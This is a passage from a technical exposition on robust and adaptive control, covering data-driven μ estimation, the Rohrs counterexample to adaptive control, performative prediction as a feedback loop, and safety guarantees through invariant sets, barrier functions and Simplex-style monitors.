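Engineers can also use the plant's response to search for a peak. In a *power iteration*, they send a signal through the plant, record the output, reverse it in time and send it through again. They then reverse the second output to get the next input. Each round multiplies the signal at every frequency by the square of the gain there. The bracket's gain is about 50 times higher at its peak than at the two test frequencies, so each round amplifies the signal about 2500 times more at the peak than at those frequencies. If the first input contains some energy at ω₀ and the recordings are long enough, the resonance soon dominates the signal.

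Guerrero, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas adapt this idea to μ in *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025). Between passes, their algorithm rescales the parts of the signal that belong to different unknown blocks, in line with the assumed structure. For a system with three inputs and three outputs, one round of the algorithm as written takes ten experiments, and it typically converged within 15 to 30 rounds, or 150 to 300 experiments. They ran all of these experiments in simulation.

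The method doesn't need a model of the known part G₀, but it assumes that G₀ is linear, constant in time and stable, with equal numbers of inputs and outputs and no instantaneous response. Δ must also be stable, and the engineer has to know how it divides into blocks. The experimenter must be free to choose every input and to record for long enough that start-up effects become negligible.

Guerrero and colleagues estimate how much error the loop can tolerate, so the size of the actual error, Δ, must be found another way. Their estimate is a lower bound on μ, so it cannot prove stability, and they leave an upper bound to future work. They also run their experiments on G₀ alone. A real machine always includes its neglected dynamics, so the method would measure its tolerance to changes beyond those dynamics.

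Noise is a serious problem. In one test the true μ was 3.48, so the loop tolerated any Δ smaller than 0.29. The table shows the algorithm's estimates as the variance of the output noise increased.

| Noise variance | Estimated μ | Implied tolerance for Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 3.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.00001 | 4.74 | 0.21 |
| 0.0001 | 8.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 22.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 65.5 | 0.02 |

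With noise, the estimate is no longer a lower bound. The errors in this test are on the cautious side, but an engineer who relied on the last row would reject a loop that tolerates errors almost twenty times larger.

### A model that is good for one controller

The controller that runs during an experiment affects what we can learn from the data. In the extreme case where the reference r stays at zero and only disturbances move the plant, the controller sets u = −Ky at every moment, so the model y = −u/K fits the data perfectly, whatever the plant is.

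Less extreme versions caused trouble when control engineers alternated between identification and redesign. They fitted a model to data from the running loop, used it to design a better controller, installed that controller and repeated the process. Early rounds could go well before a later one made the loop perform badly or destabilised it. The control theorist Brian Anderson concluded that a model identified under one controller is reliable only for a limited range of other controllers, even if it reproduces the current loop almost perfectly.

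A plant with two neglected lags, like the car, shows how this happens. Suppose the real plant is 1/((s + 1)(0.02s + 1)²) and the model is 1/(s + 1). With K = 1, the real and predicted closed loops differ by less than 4% of the reference signal at every frequency. The engineer then wants a loop ten times faster and calculates K = 19. This works fairly well, with deviations decaying as e^(−12.9t) instead of the predicted e^(−20t). For another tenfold increase in speed, the engineer calculates K = 199, but the real loop then oscillates with an amplitude that grows as e^(7.4t).

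Refitting the model after the second round wouldn't have prevented this, because no model of the form b/(s + a) with positive b has an upper limit on K, whereas the real plant has a limit of 104.

The ν-gap gives a conservative estimate of how far the model can be trusted. The gap between this plant and its model is about 0.038, and a controller K has a stability margin of 1/√(1 + K²) on the model. The margin exceeds the gap for K up to about 26, so the guarantee covers the second controller but not the third. Calculating the gap requires knowing the real plant, so in practice the engineer has to get it from an error bound, which depends on all the assumptions already described.

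Gevers's *Identification and Validation for Robust Control* therefore studies the choice of identification and validation methods together with the stability and performance of the resulting controller. It also helps to compare predictions with measurements of the new loop. In *Performance Validation of the Caltech Ducted-Fan at a Fixed Operating Point*, Lim, Trotoux and Doyle (1999) built sets of possible model errors from measurements and prior assumptions, then compared the closed-loop performance predicted from such a set for a given controller with the measured performance. This comparison can expose a bad bound only after the controller is installed, which is a good reason to change controllers in small steps.

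## When the system in the loop learns

When engineers alternate between identification and redesign, the controller stays fixed between rounds, so each round can have its own stability proof. An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own coefficients while it runs, so it can handle a plant whose parameters are not known in advance. But its changes are no longer separated into rounds that can each have a proof, and the adjustment rule adds another system to the loop, with its own gain.

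Nguyen writes in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* that unstable adaptive control contributed to the crash of a NASA X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s. By about 1980, several groups had proved that adaptive loops were stable from any starting point, but only under assumptions that turned out to be very important.

### The standard adaptation law

Suppose that the nominal model is 2/(s + 1) and that the engineer wants the output y to follow a target y_M, which is the reference r passed through 3/(s + 3). The controller is

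u = k_r r + k_y y

An engineer who trusted the model would set k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, which makes the output match the target exactly. An adaptive controller starts from other values and corrects them using the error e = y_M − y:

k̇_r = re,  k̇_y = ye

If the output is too low while r is positive, for example, k_r rises. This is the simplest form of *model reference adaptive control*.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, point out that the stability proofs for these algorithms all assume a known *relative degree*, the number of the plant's poles minus the number of its zeros. In a stable plant without unstable zeros, each extra pole delays a sine wave by an additional angle that approaches 90° as the frequency rises. The assumption therefore amounts to knowing the plant's phase at high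 frequencies, where models are usually least accurate. Even one neglected lag, however fast, adds a pole and violates the assumption.

The proofs needed the assumption because they relied on passivity. Let w be the signal that a coefficient multiplies, either r or y. The adaptation law turns the error into a contribution to the command by multiplying, integrating and multiplying again:

v(t) = w(t) ∫₀ᵗ w(τ)e(τ) dτ

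If q is the integral, then q̇ = we, so the integral of ev up to time T is the integral of qq̇, which equals q(T)²/2 and is never negative. The learner is therefore passive for any w. By the passivity theorem, the loop is then stable, whatever the learner's gain, if the rest of the loop keeps its phase within ±90° with some margin, as 3/(s + 3) does.

### Infinite gain

Neglected lags push the rest of the loop past 90°, and the passivity argument fails. The obvious fallback is the small-gain theorem, but Rohrs and his co-authors proved that the learner's gain is infinite. Let the error and the signal w contain sine waves of the same frequency, say e = a sin ω₀t and w = b + c sin ω₀t. Their product is

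we = ab sin ω₀t + (ac/2)(1 − cos 2ω₀t)

The constant ac/2 appears because the two sine waves rise and fall together. The integrator accumulates it, so

v(t) = (ac/2) t (b + c sin ω₀t) + bounded terms

The input's amplitude stays constant while the output grows in proportion to time. After T seconds the ratio of the output's norm to the input's norm is about cT√((b² + c²/2)/6). With b = c = 1 this is T/2, or 50 after 100 seconds. The same growth occurs at any phase shift between the sine waves except exactly a quarter of a cycle, where ac/2 becomes zero.

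No finite number bounds that ratio for all T, so the small-gain condition fails unless the rest of the loop has zero gain.

An infinite gain doesn't by itself make a loop unstable, since an ordinary integrator has one too. Rohrs and his co-authors describe two ways it can destabilize this loop. If the rest of the loop delays the shared frequency by 180°, the learner's growing sine wave returns in step with itself and reinforces the error. At other frequencies, the coefficients may drift out of the range in which the real loop is stable, because they contain the growing term (ac/2)t.

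### Rohrs's counterexample

To test these arguments, they simulated the adaptive law on a plant with two neglected poles:

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor looks harmless because its poles, at −15 ± 2j, are well damped and about fifteen times faster than the modeled pole. With fixed coefficients, the loop stays stable until k_y falls below −17.03, far from the ideal value of −1. Every run started from the safe values k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14. The last run used a less damped factor, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), instead.

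| Reference | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, then instability |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | output settles for a long time, then instability |
| 2 | 0.1 sin 8t | unstable, with the less damped factor |

At 16.1 radians per second, the controlled plant has a phase lag of 180°. When the reference oscillated at that frequency, the oscillation and the coefficients grew steadily until the loop gain passed 1, even though the coefficients were still well inside the range that would have been safe if they had stayed fixed. At 8 radians per second, the lag is only 133°, and a slightly larger sine wave in the reference did no visible harm.

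A short calculation reproduces the run with the constant disturbance. Since r = 0, the target is zero and only k_y changes. Write K for −k_y and d for the disturbance. At low frequencies the plant multiplies its input by 2, so the measured output settles near d/(1 + 2K), and the adaptation law becomes

K̇ = d²/(1 + 2K)²

With d = 3, K climbs from 0.65 to the stability limit of 17.03 in about 800 seconds, while the output error falls from 1.3 to 0.09. An operator watching only the output would see thirteen minutes of steady improvement before the loop failed. With a disturbance of 0.3, the climb takes a hundred times as long, about 22 hours, which agrees with the inverse-square rule that Rohrs and his co-authors give.

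Unlike in a fixed linear loop, a disturbance can cause instability here, because it keeps the error away from zero and the learner keeps raising K in response. The instability also requires the unmodeled dynamics. On the nominal model, K would still rise forever, but the loop is stable for every positive K. This controller would have passed both a robustness test at the starting coefficients and a separate check on the size of the disturbance.

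### The replies

Egardt had pointed out in 1978 that adaptive controllers lacked robustness, but the counterexample made the subject controversial. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) concluded that engineers could not use any of the algorithms with confidence, because they would become unstable with high probability. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) corrected errors in the simulations but still did not consider the algorithms serious practical alternatives. In the 1985 paper, they accepted their use where a backup controller or some other "safety net" can guarantee stability.

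The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He welcomed the challenge to "the adaptive establishment" but thought that the infinite-gain argument missed part of the problem. A constant reference carries enough information to determine only one coefficient, and the controller was adjusting two. For a constant r, the output equals the target whenever

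k_r = 0.5 − k_y

Every point on this line satisfies the adaptation law equally well, so a small disturbance can push the coefficients along it. The ideal pair (1.5, −1) lies on the line, but so does (18.5, −18), where the real loop is unstable. Åström's rule was "don't fit a model to bad data". He proposed using a reference that varies enough to determine both coefficients, at frequencies low enough for the model to be accurate. If the reference doesn't vary enough, the engineer can add a test signal or switch the adaptation off.

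Brian Anderson, who later warned about iterative redesign, had argued in 1982 that the nominal adaptive loop settles exponentially if its inputs are varied enough, and that a loop that settles exponentially tolerates some modeling error. Rohrs and his co-authors agreed, but added that the tolerated error may be extremely small and that high-frequency inputs, however varied, cause the trouble.

The passivity condition was also stronger than it had to be. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, prove a criterion for learners that change slowly compared with the rest of the loop. For one coefficient the idea is to average. Suppose that k_y stays at −0.65, only k_r learns, and the reference is r₁ + r₂ sin ωt. If H is the response of the controlled plant, errors in k_r shrink on average when

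r₁²H(0) + (r₂²/2) Re H(jω) > 0

where Re means the real part. The real part is negative wherever the phase lag is between 90° and 270°, so such frequencies do harm, but enough signal power at low frequencies can outweigh it. In the counterexample Re H at 16.1 radians per second is −7% of H(0). With r₁ = 0.3, the limit on r₂ is therefore about 1.6, and the unstable run used 1.85. The agreement is only suggestive, since both coefficients were learning in that run and not especially slowly.

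Some adaptive controllers did work, and *Uncertainty in Sampled Systems* (1985) offers a possible reason. If the engineer filters out high frequencies and samples slowly enough, the discrete-time system may contain very little uncertainty, and the phase condition may hold after all. Rohrs, Stein and Åström published *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* the same year.

Åström's explanation seems more useful to a designer, because it identifies something to change. But under this explanation, stability depends on the signals the loop receives, so a designer cannot rely on it to guarantee stability for every reference and every small disturbance.

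### Zero margin in the gap metric

Robust control theorists later reached a similar conclusion without a simulation. Georgiou and Smith (2001), in *Remarks on "Robustness analysis of nonlinear feedback systems"*, describe two adaptive controllers from their earlier work whose robustness margin in the gap metric is zero, which means that arbitrarily small changes to the plant, measured in that metric, can destabilise them. In the proof, a constant disturbance at the plant's input, however small, drives the learned coefficient to infinity. Any real plant with a delay tolerates only a finite feedback gain. Shortening the delay raises that limit and brings the plant closer to its model, but the coefficient still eventually exceeds the limit.

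French, in *Gap Metric Robustness of Adaptive Controllers*, shows that the verdict depends on how fast the coefficient can grow. For the plant ẏ = θy + u with unknown θ, a standard controller applies u = −(θ̂ + 1)y, where

θ̂(t) = ∫₀ᵗ αy² dτ

and α sets the speed of learning. French replaces the integral with its fourth root and proves that the margin is then above zero for every θ, although it may shrink as θ or the disturbances grow. The theorem covers only disturbances with finite total energy, which excludes a constant one. Against a constant disturbance the standard coefficient eventually grows like t^(1/3) and the modified one like t^(1/6). The second is much slower, but it is still unbounded.

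The earlier margin of zero came partly from the definition of stability. In *A biased approach to nonlinear robust stability and performance*, French and Bian allow bounds with a constant offset, much as the nonlinear small-gain theorem does for rounding errors. They then obtain a useful guarantee for an adaptive example where the theory without offsets could not establish any margin.

A finite gain isn't enough if it is very large. According to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), Cusumano and Poolla solved the general problem in 1988 of designing adaptive controllers with finite closed-loop gain. But their bounds on the gain grow so fast with parameter uncertainty that they guarantee only negligible robustness.

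### What the remedies guarantee

Most remedies restrict the learner, and the run with the constant disturbance of 3 is a convenient test for them. *Slow adaptation* multiplies the adaptation law by a small number. This makes averaging arguments valid and prevents rapid interactions between the learner and the neglected poles, but it doesn't stop drift. With a factor of 0.01, K still reaches the stability limit, after 22 hours instead of 13 minutes.

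A *dead zone* switches the adaptation off whenever the error is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, learning stops at K = 14.5 and the loop remains stable. With a threshold of 0.05, learning would continue to K = 29.5, but the loop becomes unstable before K reaches that value. The method guarantees that the coefficients stop changing once the error is below the threshold, so the engineer has to know how large an error the disturbance can cause and accept errors up to that size.

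*Projection* keeps each coefficient inside a range chosen in advance. If K may not exceed 10, this drift stops at 10, and the frozen loop is stable. The coefficients stay bounded under any disturbance, but the designer has to know a range that is safe for the real plant, including its neglected part. A range that is safe for fixed coefficients may also be unsafe while they are changing. In the run with the 16.1 radian reference, instability began while the coefficients were still inside that range.

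Another group of remedies adds a leak that pulls the coefficients back towards zero. In the *σ-modification* the drift equation becomes

K̇ = d²/(1 + 2K)² − σK

With σ = 0.001 and d = 3, K settles near 12.8. The loop is safe for constant disturbances up to about 4.6 but not for larger ones. The leak also makes the learner's gain finite, at most w_max²/σ, where w_max is the largest value of |w|. For w_max = 1 that bound is 1000, so the small-gain theorem would require a gain below 0.001 in the rest of the loop. Most of the protection comes from details of the equation that a gain bound doesn't include.

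The leak stays active even when nothing is wrong, so the output no longer converges exactly to the target. Nguyen illustrates this trade-off with a different damping term. His plant is unstable on its own, and the target output is 1. Under very fast standard adaptation, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilises the loop. With the damping term, the loop tolerates any delay up to 0.28 seconds, but the output settles at 1.5. If the uncertainty could destabilise the loop, his guarantee also requires an upper bound on the size of the uncertainty.

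*Rich excitation*, the remedy Åström favoured, changes the signals and leaves the adaptation law alone. It can make the nominal loop settle exponentially and so gives a margin above zero, though perhaps a tiny one. The drawback is that the plant has to keep moving so that the controller can learn, which may be unpleasant for passengers in an aircraft.

Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, tested the counterexample in flight. They used a small unmanned aircraft with a commercial autopilot as the nominal plant, and added artificial unmodeled dynamics between the aircraft and the adaptive controller. *L1 adaptive control* estimates the uncertainty quickly but sends its commands through a low-pass filter, so that fast learning does not produce fast commands. They report stable and predictable behaviour in flight, and a theoretical delay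 margin that stays above zero however fast the estimation is. The team included developers of the method, but also Lena Valavani, who helped devise the counterexample. The flights are good evidence that the method avoids the particular failures she and Rohrs found. For other unmodeled dynamics, the case for stability depends on the theory, in which the filter plays the same role as roll-off in a fixed design.

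The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends designing a robust fixed controller before adding adaptation. That controller keeps the loop stable over the declared range of plants, and the learner then improves performance. The book also reports that robust design generally improves the transients during adaptation.

### A learner with finite gain

When people respond to a model's predictions, retraining the model also puts a learner in a loop. Perdomo et al. (2020) call this *performative prediction* and give a convergence condition very close to a small-gain condition.

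Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that people produce once an organisation has deployed that model. The organisation then collects new data and fits the next model to it:

θₖ₊₁ = G(θₖ), where G(θ) minimises over φ the average loss ℓ(z; φ) for z drawn from D(θ)

Convergence depends on three numbers. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the population moves when the model changes. If the parameters change by 1, the old distribution can be turned into the new one by moving the data at most ε on average. The *smoothness* β limits how much the loss's gradient with respect to φ can change when a data point moves by 1. The *strong convexity* γ is the least rate at which the gradient rises as φ moves away from the minimum, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply around the best model for the data.

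To derive the condition, take two deployed models θ and θ′. Write f and f′ for the average losses on the populations they create, and g = G(θ) and g′ = G(θ′) for the refitted models. The gradient of f is zero at g, so strong convexity gives

γ‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖∇f(g′)‖

The gradient of f′ is zero at g′, so the right-hand side equals ‖∇f(g′) − ∇f′(g′)‖. These are averages of the same function over two populations that differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and the function changes by at most β per unit of movement. Therefore

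‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖

If εβ/γ < 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and the sequence converges to a single model that is optimal for the population it creates. When εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance to that model falls by a factor of about a thousand in ten rounds. In control terms, the population has gain ε, the retraining step has gain at most β/γ, and their product has to be below 1. These gains apply to differences between two signals, so the models converge to one point rather than just staying bounded.

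The condition can fail in a simple setting. Suppose an app forecasts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. A forecast of 30 minutes is accurate, and each extra minute in the forecast lowers the real time by ε minutes. The company uses half the squared error as its loss, so β = γ = 1 and each new forecast equals the last observed average. If the first forecast is 8 minutes above 30, then with ε = 0.5 the next three differ from 30 by −4, 2 and −1 minutes. With ε = 1 the differences alternate between 8 and −8. With ε = 1.5 they are 8, −12, 18, −27 and so on, until the drivers' response is no longer linear.

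Slower learning helps in this case. If the company moves its forecast only a fraction η of the way towards the new average, each round multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 + ε), and with ε = 1.5 the forecasts converge for every η below 0.8. If the feedback has the opposite sign, as when a song's predicted popularity determines how often a service recommends it, each round multiplies the error by 1 + η(ε − 1), which exceeds 1 for every positive η when ε = 1.5. Both loops fail the gain condition, so we need to know the sign of the feedback to tell that slower learning can make the first one converge.

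The condition also assumes that the population responds only to the model now in use. Suppose that drivers respond with ε = 0.5 to a forecast that stays the same, but also react to changes, avoiding the road a little more when the forecast has just gone up:

xₖ₊₁ = −0.5xₖ − 0.3(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

where x is the deviation from 30 minutes. A company that tested each forecast until traffic settled would measure a sensitivity of 0.5 and conclude that retraining converges. In fact, the errors grow by about 8% a round. The drivers' memory is unmodeled dynamics, and slow tests miss it just as gentle driving misses a throttle lag. A bound on the response to the whole history of forecasts would have caught it, because the total weight on past deviations is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

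## From stability to safety

The convergence conditions for learning loops describe where a loop ends up, but a safety requirement forbids the system from ever entering certain states, even briefly on the way to a harmless equilibrium.

Suppose that a robot drives towards a wall at a speed proportional to the remaining distance d:

v = αd

In this model the distance shrinks as e^(−αt), and the robot never touches the wall. Suppose that commands actually take effect τ seconds late, a delay the model omits. The loop stays stable as long as ατ is below π/2, or 1.57. But once ατ exceeds 1/e, or 0.37, the distance falls below zero before it settles, so the robot hits the wall. With α = 2 per second and τ = 0.5 seconds, a robot that starts 1 metre away hits the wall at 2 metres per second. This loop still passes the small-gain test, since the product of the two gains peaks at 0.76, below the limit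 of 1.

### Energy gain and peak gain

Part of the problem is that the test uses the H-infinity norm, an *energy gain*, which compares signals by their total energy. A safety limit usually concerns the largest value a signal reaches, so the relevant measure is the *peak gain*, the largest ratio of max|y| to max|u|. For a linear system with impulse response g(t), the peak gain is ∫|g(t)| dt.

Energy gain and peak gain can differ considerably. The system (s − a)/(s + a) passes every sine wave without changing its amplitude, so its energy gain is 1. If we hold the input at 1 until the output settles at −1, then switch the input to −1, the output jumps to −3. The input never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but the output reaches 3, so the peak gain is 3.

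Energy methods can still limit a state at each moment if the disturbance has limited total energy. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, certifies an energy gain of γ from a disturbance w to an output z by finding a function V of the state, never negative, with

V̇ ≤ γ²|w|² − |z|²

Integrating gives V(x(T)) ≤ V(x(0)) + γ²∫|w|² dt. A short gust adds little to the right-hand side, but a steady wind keeps adding to it, so the bound eventually becomes useless. Tedrake's example of a practical guarantee, that a drone won't crash as long as gusts stay below 35 miles an hour, depends on the peak wind speed.

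### Sets that the state never leaves

A system with one state variable is enough to show how peak bounds work:

xₖ₊₁ = 0.8xₖ + wₖ, with |wₖ| ≤ 0.1

If |x| is at most 0.5, the next value is at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the state never leaves the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Such an interval is a *robust invariant set*, a set Ω with

Ax + w ∈ Ω for every x in Ω and every allowed w

*Worst-case reachability* follows the same system forward from a known start and collects every state that some disturbance could produce:

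Xₙ₊₁ = AXₙ ⊕ W

where ⊕ adds each member of one set to each member of the other. Starting from zero, the example can reach 0.1 after one step, 0.18 after two and 0.244 after three, and it approaches 0.5. No smaller interval is therefore invariant. With many state variables these sets are harder to handle. Tedrake points out that their description gets longer at every step, and that engineers can replace them with simpler sets that contain them, at the price of more conservatism. Rakovic, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, approximate the smallest invariant set by sets that are themselves invariant.

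*Input-to-state stability* is the bound from the nonlinear small-gain theorem, applied to the state and without the constant offset:

|xₖ| ≤ β(|x₀|, k) + γ(max|w|)

In the example the right-hand side is 0.8ᵏ|x₀| + 5 max|w|, and the factor 5 is the peak gain, 1/(1 − 0.8).

### When the omitted part reacts

So far w could be any signal of size 0.1. Suppose now that it comes from something the model omits, which also responds to the state:

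|w| ≤ 0.1 + 0.1|x|

The next value is then at most 0.9|x| + 0.1, and the smallest interval that is certain to hold the state runs from −1.0 to 1.0, so a modest reaction has doubled the limit. If the bound is 0.1 + 0.2|x| instead, the next value can be |x| + 0.1, and the state can grow by 0.1 at every step without limit.

The small-gain theorem gives the same answers. The path from w to x has a peak gain of 5, so a reaction of 0.1 makes the gain product 0.5. The old limit then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, from 0.5 to 1. A reaction of 0.2 makes the gain product 1, and the theorem no longer gives a bound.

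An engineer who treats w as a disturbance would miss this. While |x| stays below 0.05, even the stronger reaction produces no w larger than 0.11. If the engineer takes 0.11 as a fixed bound, the calculation correctly gives a limit of 0.55, but the bound holds only while x stays within the range where w was measured.

A fixed bound on w is sound only if it holds at every state the bound allows the system to reach. With the weaker reaction, we can find such a bound by iterating. A limit of 0.5 on |x| allows |w| up to 0.15, which raises the limit to 0.75, which allows |w| up to 0.175, and the limits converge to |x| ≤ 1.0 and |w| ≤ 0.2. With the stronger reaction, each round adds another 0.5 to the limit on |x|, so it grows without bound. The limit of 1.0 for the weaker reaction still holds if w responds to the largest |x| so far instead of the current one, so the omitted part can have memory.

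If the reaction is proportional to the state, it is equivalent to replacing the coefficient 0.8 with an uncertain one between 0.7 and 0.9. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, study the general case, in which the matrix A may be any member of a known family. They assume that deviations decay exponentially for the whole family, and give a necessary and sufficient condition for an invariant set to exist within the safety limits. The condition depends on which states the system can reach in the long run under the disturbance. In the example, these states fill the interval up to 1.0, so no invariant set fits within a safety limit of 0.9. With the stronger reaction, the coefficient can equal 1, so the assumption of exponential decay fails.

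### Barrier functions

For nonlinear plants, engineers often describe the safe set with a function h(x) that is positive inside it and zero on its boundary. This h is a *control barrier function* if at every state some available command gives

ḣ ≥ −αh

Then h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it can't become negative. For the robot, h is the distance d and the condition is v ≤ αd. A *safety filter* passes on an ordinary controller's command if that command meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. The robot at the wall was driving at the highest speed such a filter permits, which is why a neglected delay could make the filter fail.

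Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, already considered errors in the equations of motion. A common approach since then is to assume an input disturbance with a fixed bound δ and accept a somewhat larger safe set, h(x) + γ(δ) ≥ 0. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) presents this formula as a way to handle both unmodeled dynamics and disturbances. For unmodeled dynamics, one must also check, as in the scalar example, that the bound δ holds throughout the enlarged set. The filter also needs the exact state. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, relax that requirement with a filter that can be designed without knowing the size of the state error.

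A safe loop may be unstable. According to *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters*, an active filter can reduce the stability margins of the original design, or destabilise it, even though the state never leaves the safe set.

### An uncertainty block inside the barrier condition

Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, put the unknown block at the plant's input:

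ẋ = f(x) + g(x)(u + w), with w = Δ(u)

They limit Δ by an integral quadratic constraint that gives more weight to recent signals:

∫₀ᵀ e^(αt)(z² − w²) dt ≥ 0 for every T

Here z is the command u after it has passed through a known filter F, which does the job of the weight in earlier sections. The safety filter then looks for a command u such that

ḣ − λ(z² − w²) ≥ −αh for every w

where λ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The proof takes three lines. Multiplying by e^(αt) and rearranging shows that the rate of change of e^(αt)h is at least λe^(αt)(z² − w²). The integral of the right-hand side is never negative, by the constraint on Δ. Therefore h(T) ≥ h(0)e^(−αT), the same bound as without unmodeled dynamics.

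Only the worst w matters in practice. If one unit of input changes ḣ by b, the worst value is w = −b/(2λ), and the condition becomes

ḣ₀ ≥ −αh + b²/(4λ) + λz²

where ḣ₀ is the rate that the nominal model predicts. The last two terms are the price of the unknown block. They add up to at least |b||z|, which is what the filter would have to reserve if |w| were known never to exceed |z|. For the robot with α = 2 and λ = 1, the first of them means that the filter stops it 12.5 centimetres short of the wall.

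A constraint on the energy of w can guarantee safety at every moment, even though it doesn't limit w at any single moment, because the state adds up w over time and a brief spike cannot move it far. This argument would fail if the safety limit applied directly to the force that w represents.

In the paper's example, a point mass must get from (−10, 0) to (10, 0) past a round obstacle of radius 1.5, with an unknown delay of up to 0.13 seconds. The commands are forces, so they directly affect only the second derivative of h. The filter therefore works with ḣ + αh instead of h, and this quantity must also be non-negative at the start. With α = 5, the exponential weighting raises the largest relative error of the delay from 200% to 238%. In simulation with the full delay, the ordinary safety filter's commands oscillate and the mass cuts slightly into the obstacle. With the robust filter, the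 mass takes a wider path and the commands oscillate less.

The theorem assumes that the rest of the plant is known, that the controller measures its state, and that the omitted part acts only through the input. It also assumes that an admissible command always exists. Seiler and his co-authors warn that this last assumption can fail, because past commands feed into z, and they find it hard to analyse when it will. A smaller λ makes failure less likely but the path more cautious. The method is an improvement because it replaces an unsound proof with a sound one, but the guarantee may stop applying in the middle of a run, and a designer would still want to know what happens then.

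### Hidden states and interacting constraints

Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, use speed instead of gain to limit the omitted part. Their full system has a slow state x and a fast state z:

ẋ = f(x, z, u),  εż = g(z, x, u)

The designer treats z as settling instantly and finds a barrier function, with some margin, for the resulting smaller model. If z settles exponentially when x and u are held constant, the same controller keeps the full system safe for every ε below a threshold. In a two-variable example, the proof gives a threshold of 0.101. In a simulation, a two-link arm whose controller ignores the inductance of the motors avoids all obstacles when the inductance is small but violates the safety limits when it is larger.

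The guarantee holds only for starting states in a certified set, which restricts both x and z and shrinks as ε grows. An arm in a safe position can still leave the safe region if its motor currents start far from equilibrium, and a controller designed on the smaller model doesn't account for those currents. In another example, the neglected dynamics are in the safety filter itself, whose optimiser is still improving the command while the robot moves.

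When several safety requirements affect one another, a small-gain condition can connect them. Lyu, Xu and Hong (2020), in *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems*, proved an early version with barrier functions. In *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026) give each requirement its own function hᵢ and let a gain function γᵢⱼ translate the worst value of hⱼ into a lower limit on hᵢ. For two requirements the condition is

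γ₁₂(γ₂₁(s)) > s for every s < 0

A shortfall of 10 centimetres, for instance, must return around the loop as a shortfall of less than 10 centimetres. Positive values of h don't enter the condition, so robots that are far apart may influence each other in any way that does not reduce their safety. Wang and his co-authors use this to prove that robots are safe when they push away from obstacles and one another like compressed springs. This rule had worked in experiments but had no safety proof.

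They also apply the theorem to an input κ that reacts to the state. Their printed condition, |κ| ≥ ρ(h), holds for every input because ρ is never positive. The argument works if the condition is instead −|κ| ≥ ρ(h), which requires the reaction to be zero wherever h is positive. The designer therefore needs a buffer zone between h = 0 and real harm, and has to know that the reaction starts only in that zone.

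### What a certificate promises

A safety certificate is conditional. In *Learning Robust Safety Controllers for Uncertain Input-Affine Polynomial Systems* (2024), it guarantees that no run starting in a given initial set ever enters a given unsafe set, under any allowed disturbance. The guarantee does not cover a system that starts outside the initial set, even in a state that looks harmless.

Some certificates cover only a limited number of steps. In the scalar example with the stronger reaction, no interval is invariant, but from x = 0 the state needs at least ten steps to reach 1.0, so a ten-step guarantee is valid. If the engineer measures x = 0.2 after five steps, she can issue a new guarantee for eight more, but if she measures 0.5, the new guarantee covers only five. Because each renewal depends on the state at that time, a series of short guarantees does not amount to a permanent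 one.

Irreversible events make the choice of safe set harder. A car that is 10 metres from a wall at 20 metres a second has not hit anything, but with brakes that slow it by 8 metres a second every second it needs 25 metres to stop. The collision is already unavoidable. A useful barrier function has to exclude such states, for example

h = d − v²/(2b)

where b is the braking deceleration. If the real brakes manage only 6, the car needs 33 metres, and states that this function calls safe lie beyond the point of no return. A stability theorem is no help here. It promises that deviations will die away later, but after a crash its model no longer describes the car.

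### Monitors and fallback controllers

A certificate for a simple controller can also protect a system that runs a complicated one. In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor checks each command from the complicated, unverified controller and switches to a simple, verified fallback before the system leaves the set of states from which the fallback is known to keep it safe.

Suppose that an unverified controller adds a command c to the scalar example, that |x| must not exceed 3, and that the omitted part reacts weakly. The fallback is c = 0, which keeps |x| within 3 because 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 = 2.8. The monitor can accept c whenever

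|0.8x + c| + 0.1 + 0.1|x| ≤ 3

At x = 2, the monitor accepts commands up to 1.1. A monitor that used the fixed bound |w| ≤ 0.1 would accept commands up to 1.3, and the next state could be 3.2. The fallback would be sound, but the monitor would switch to it one step too late.

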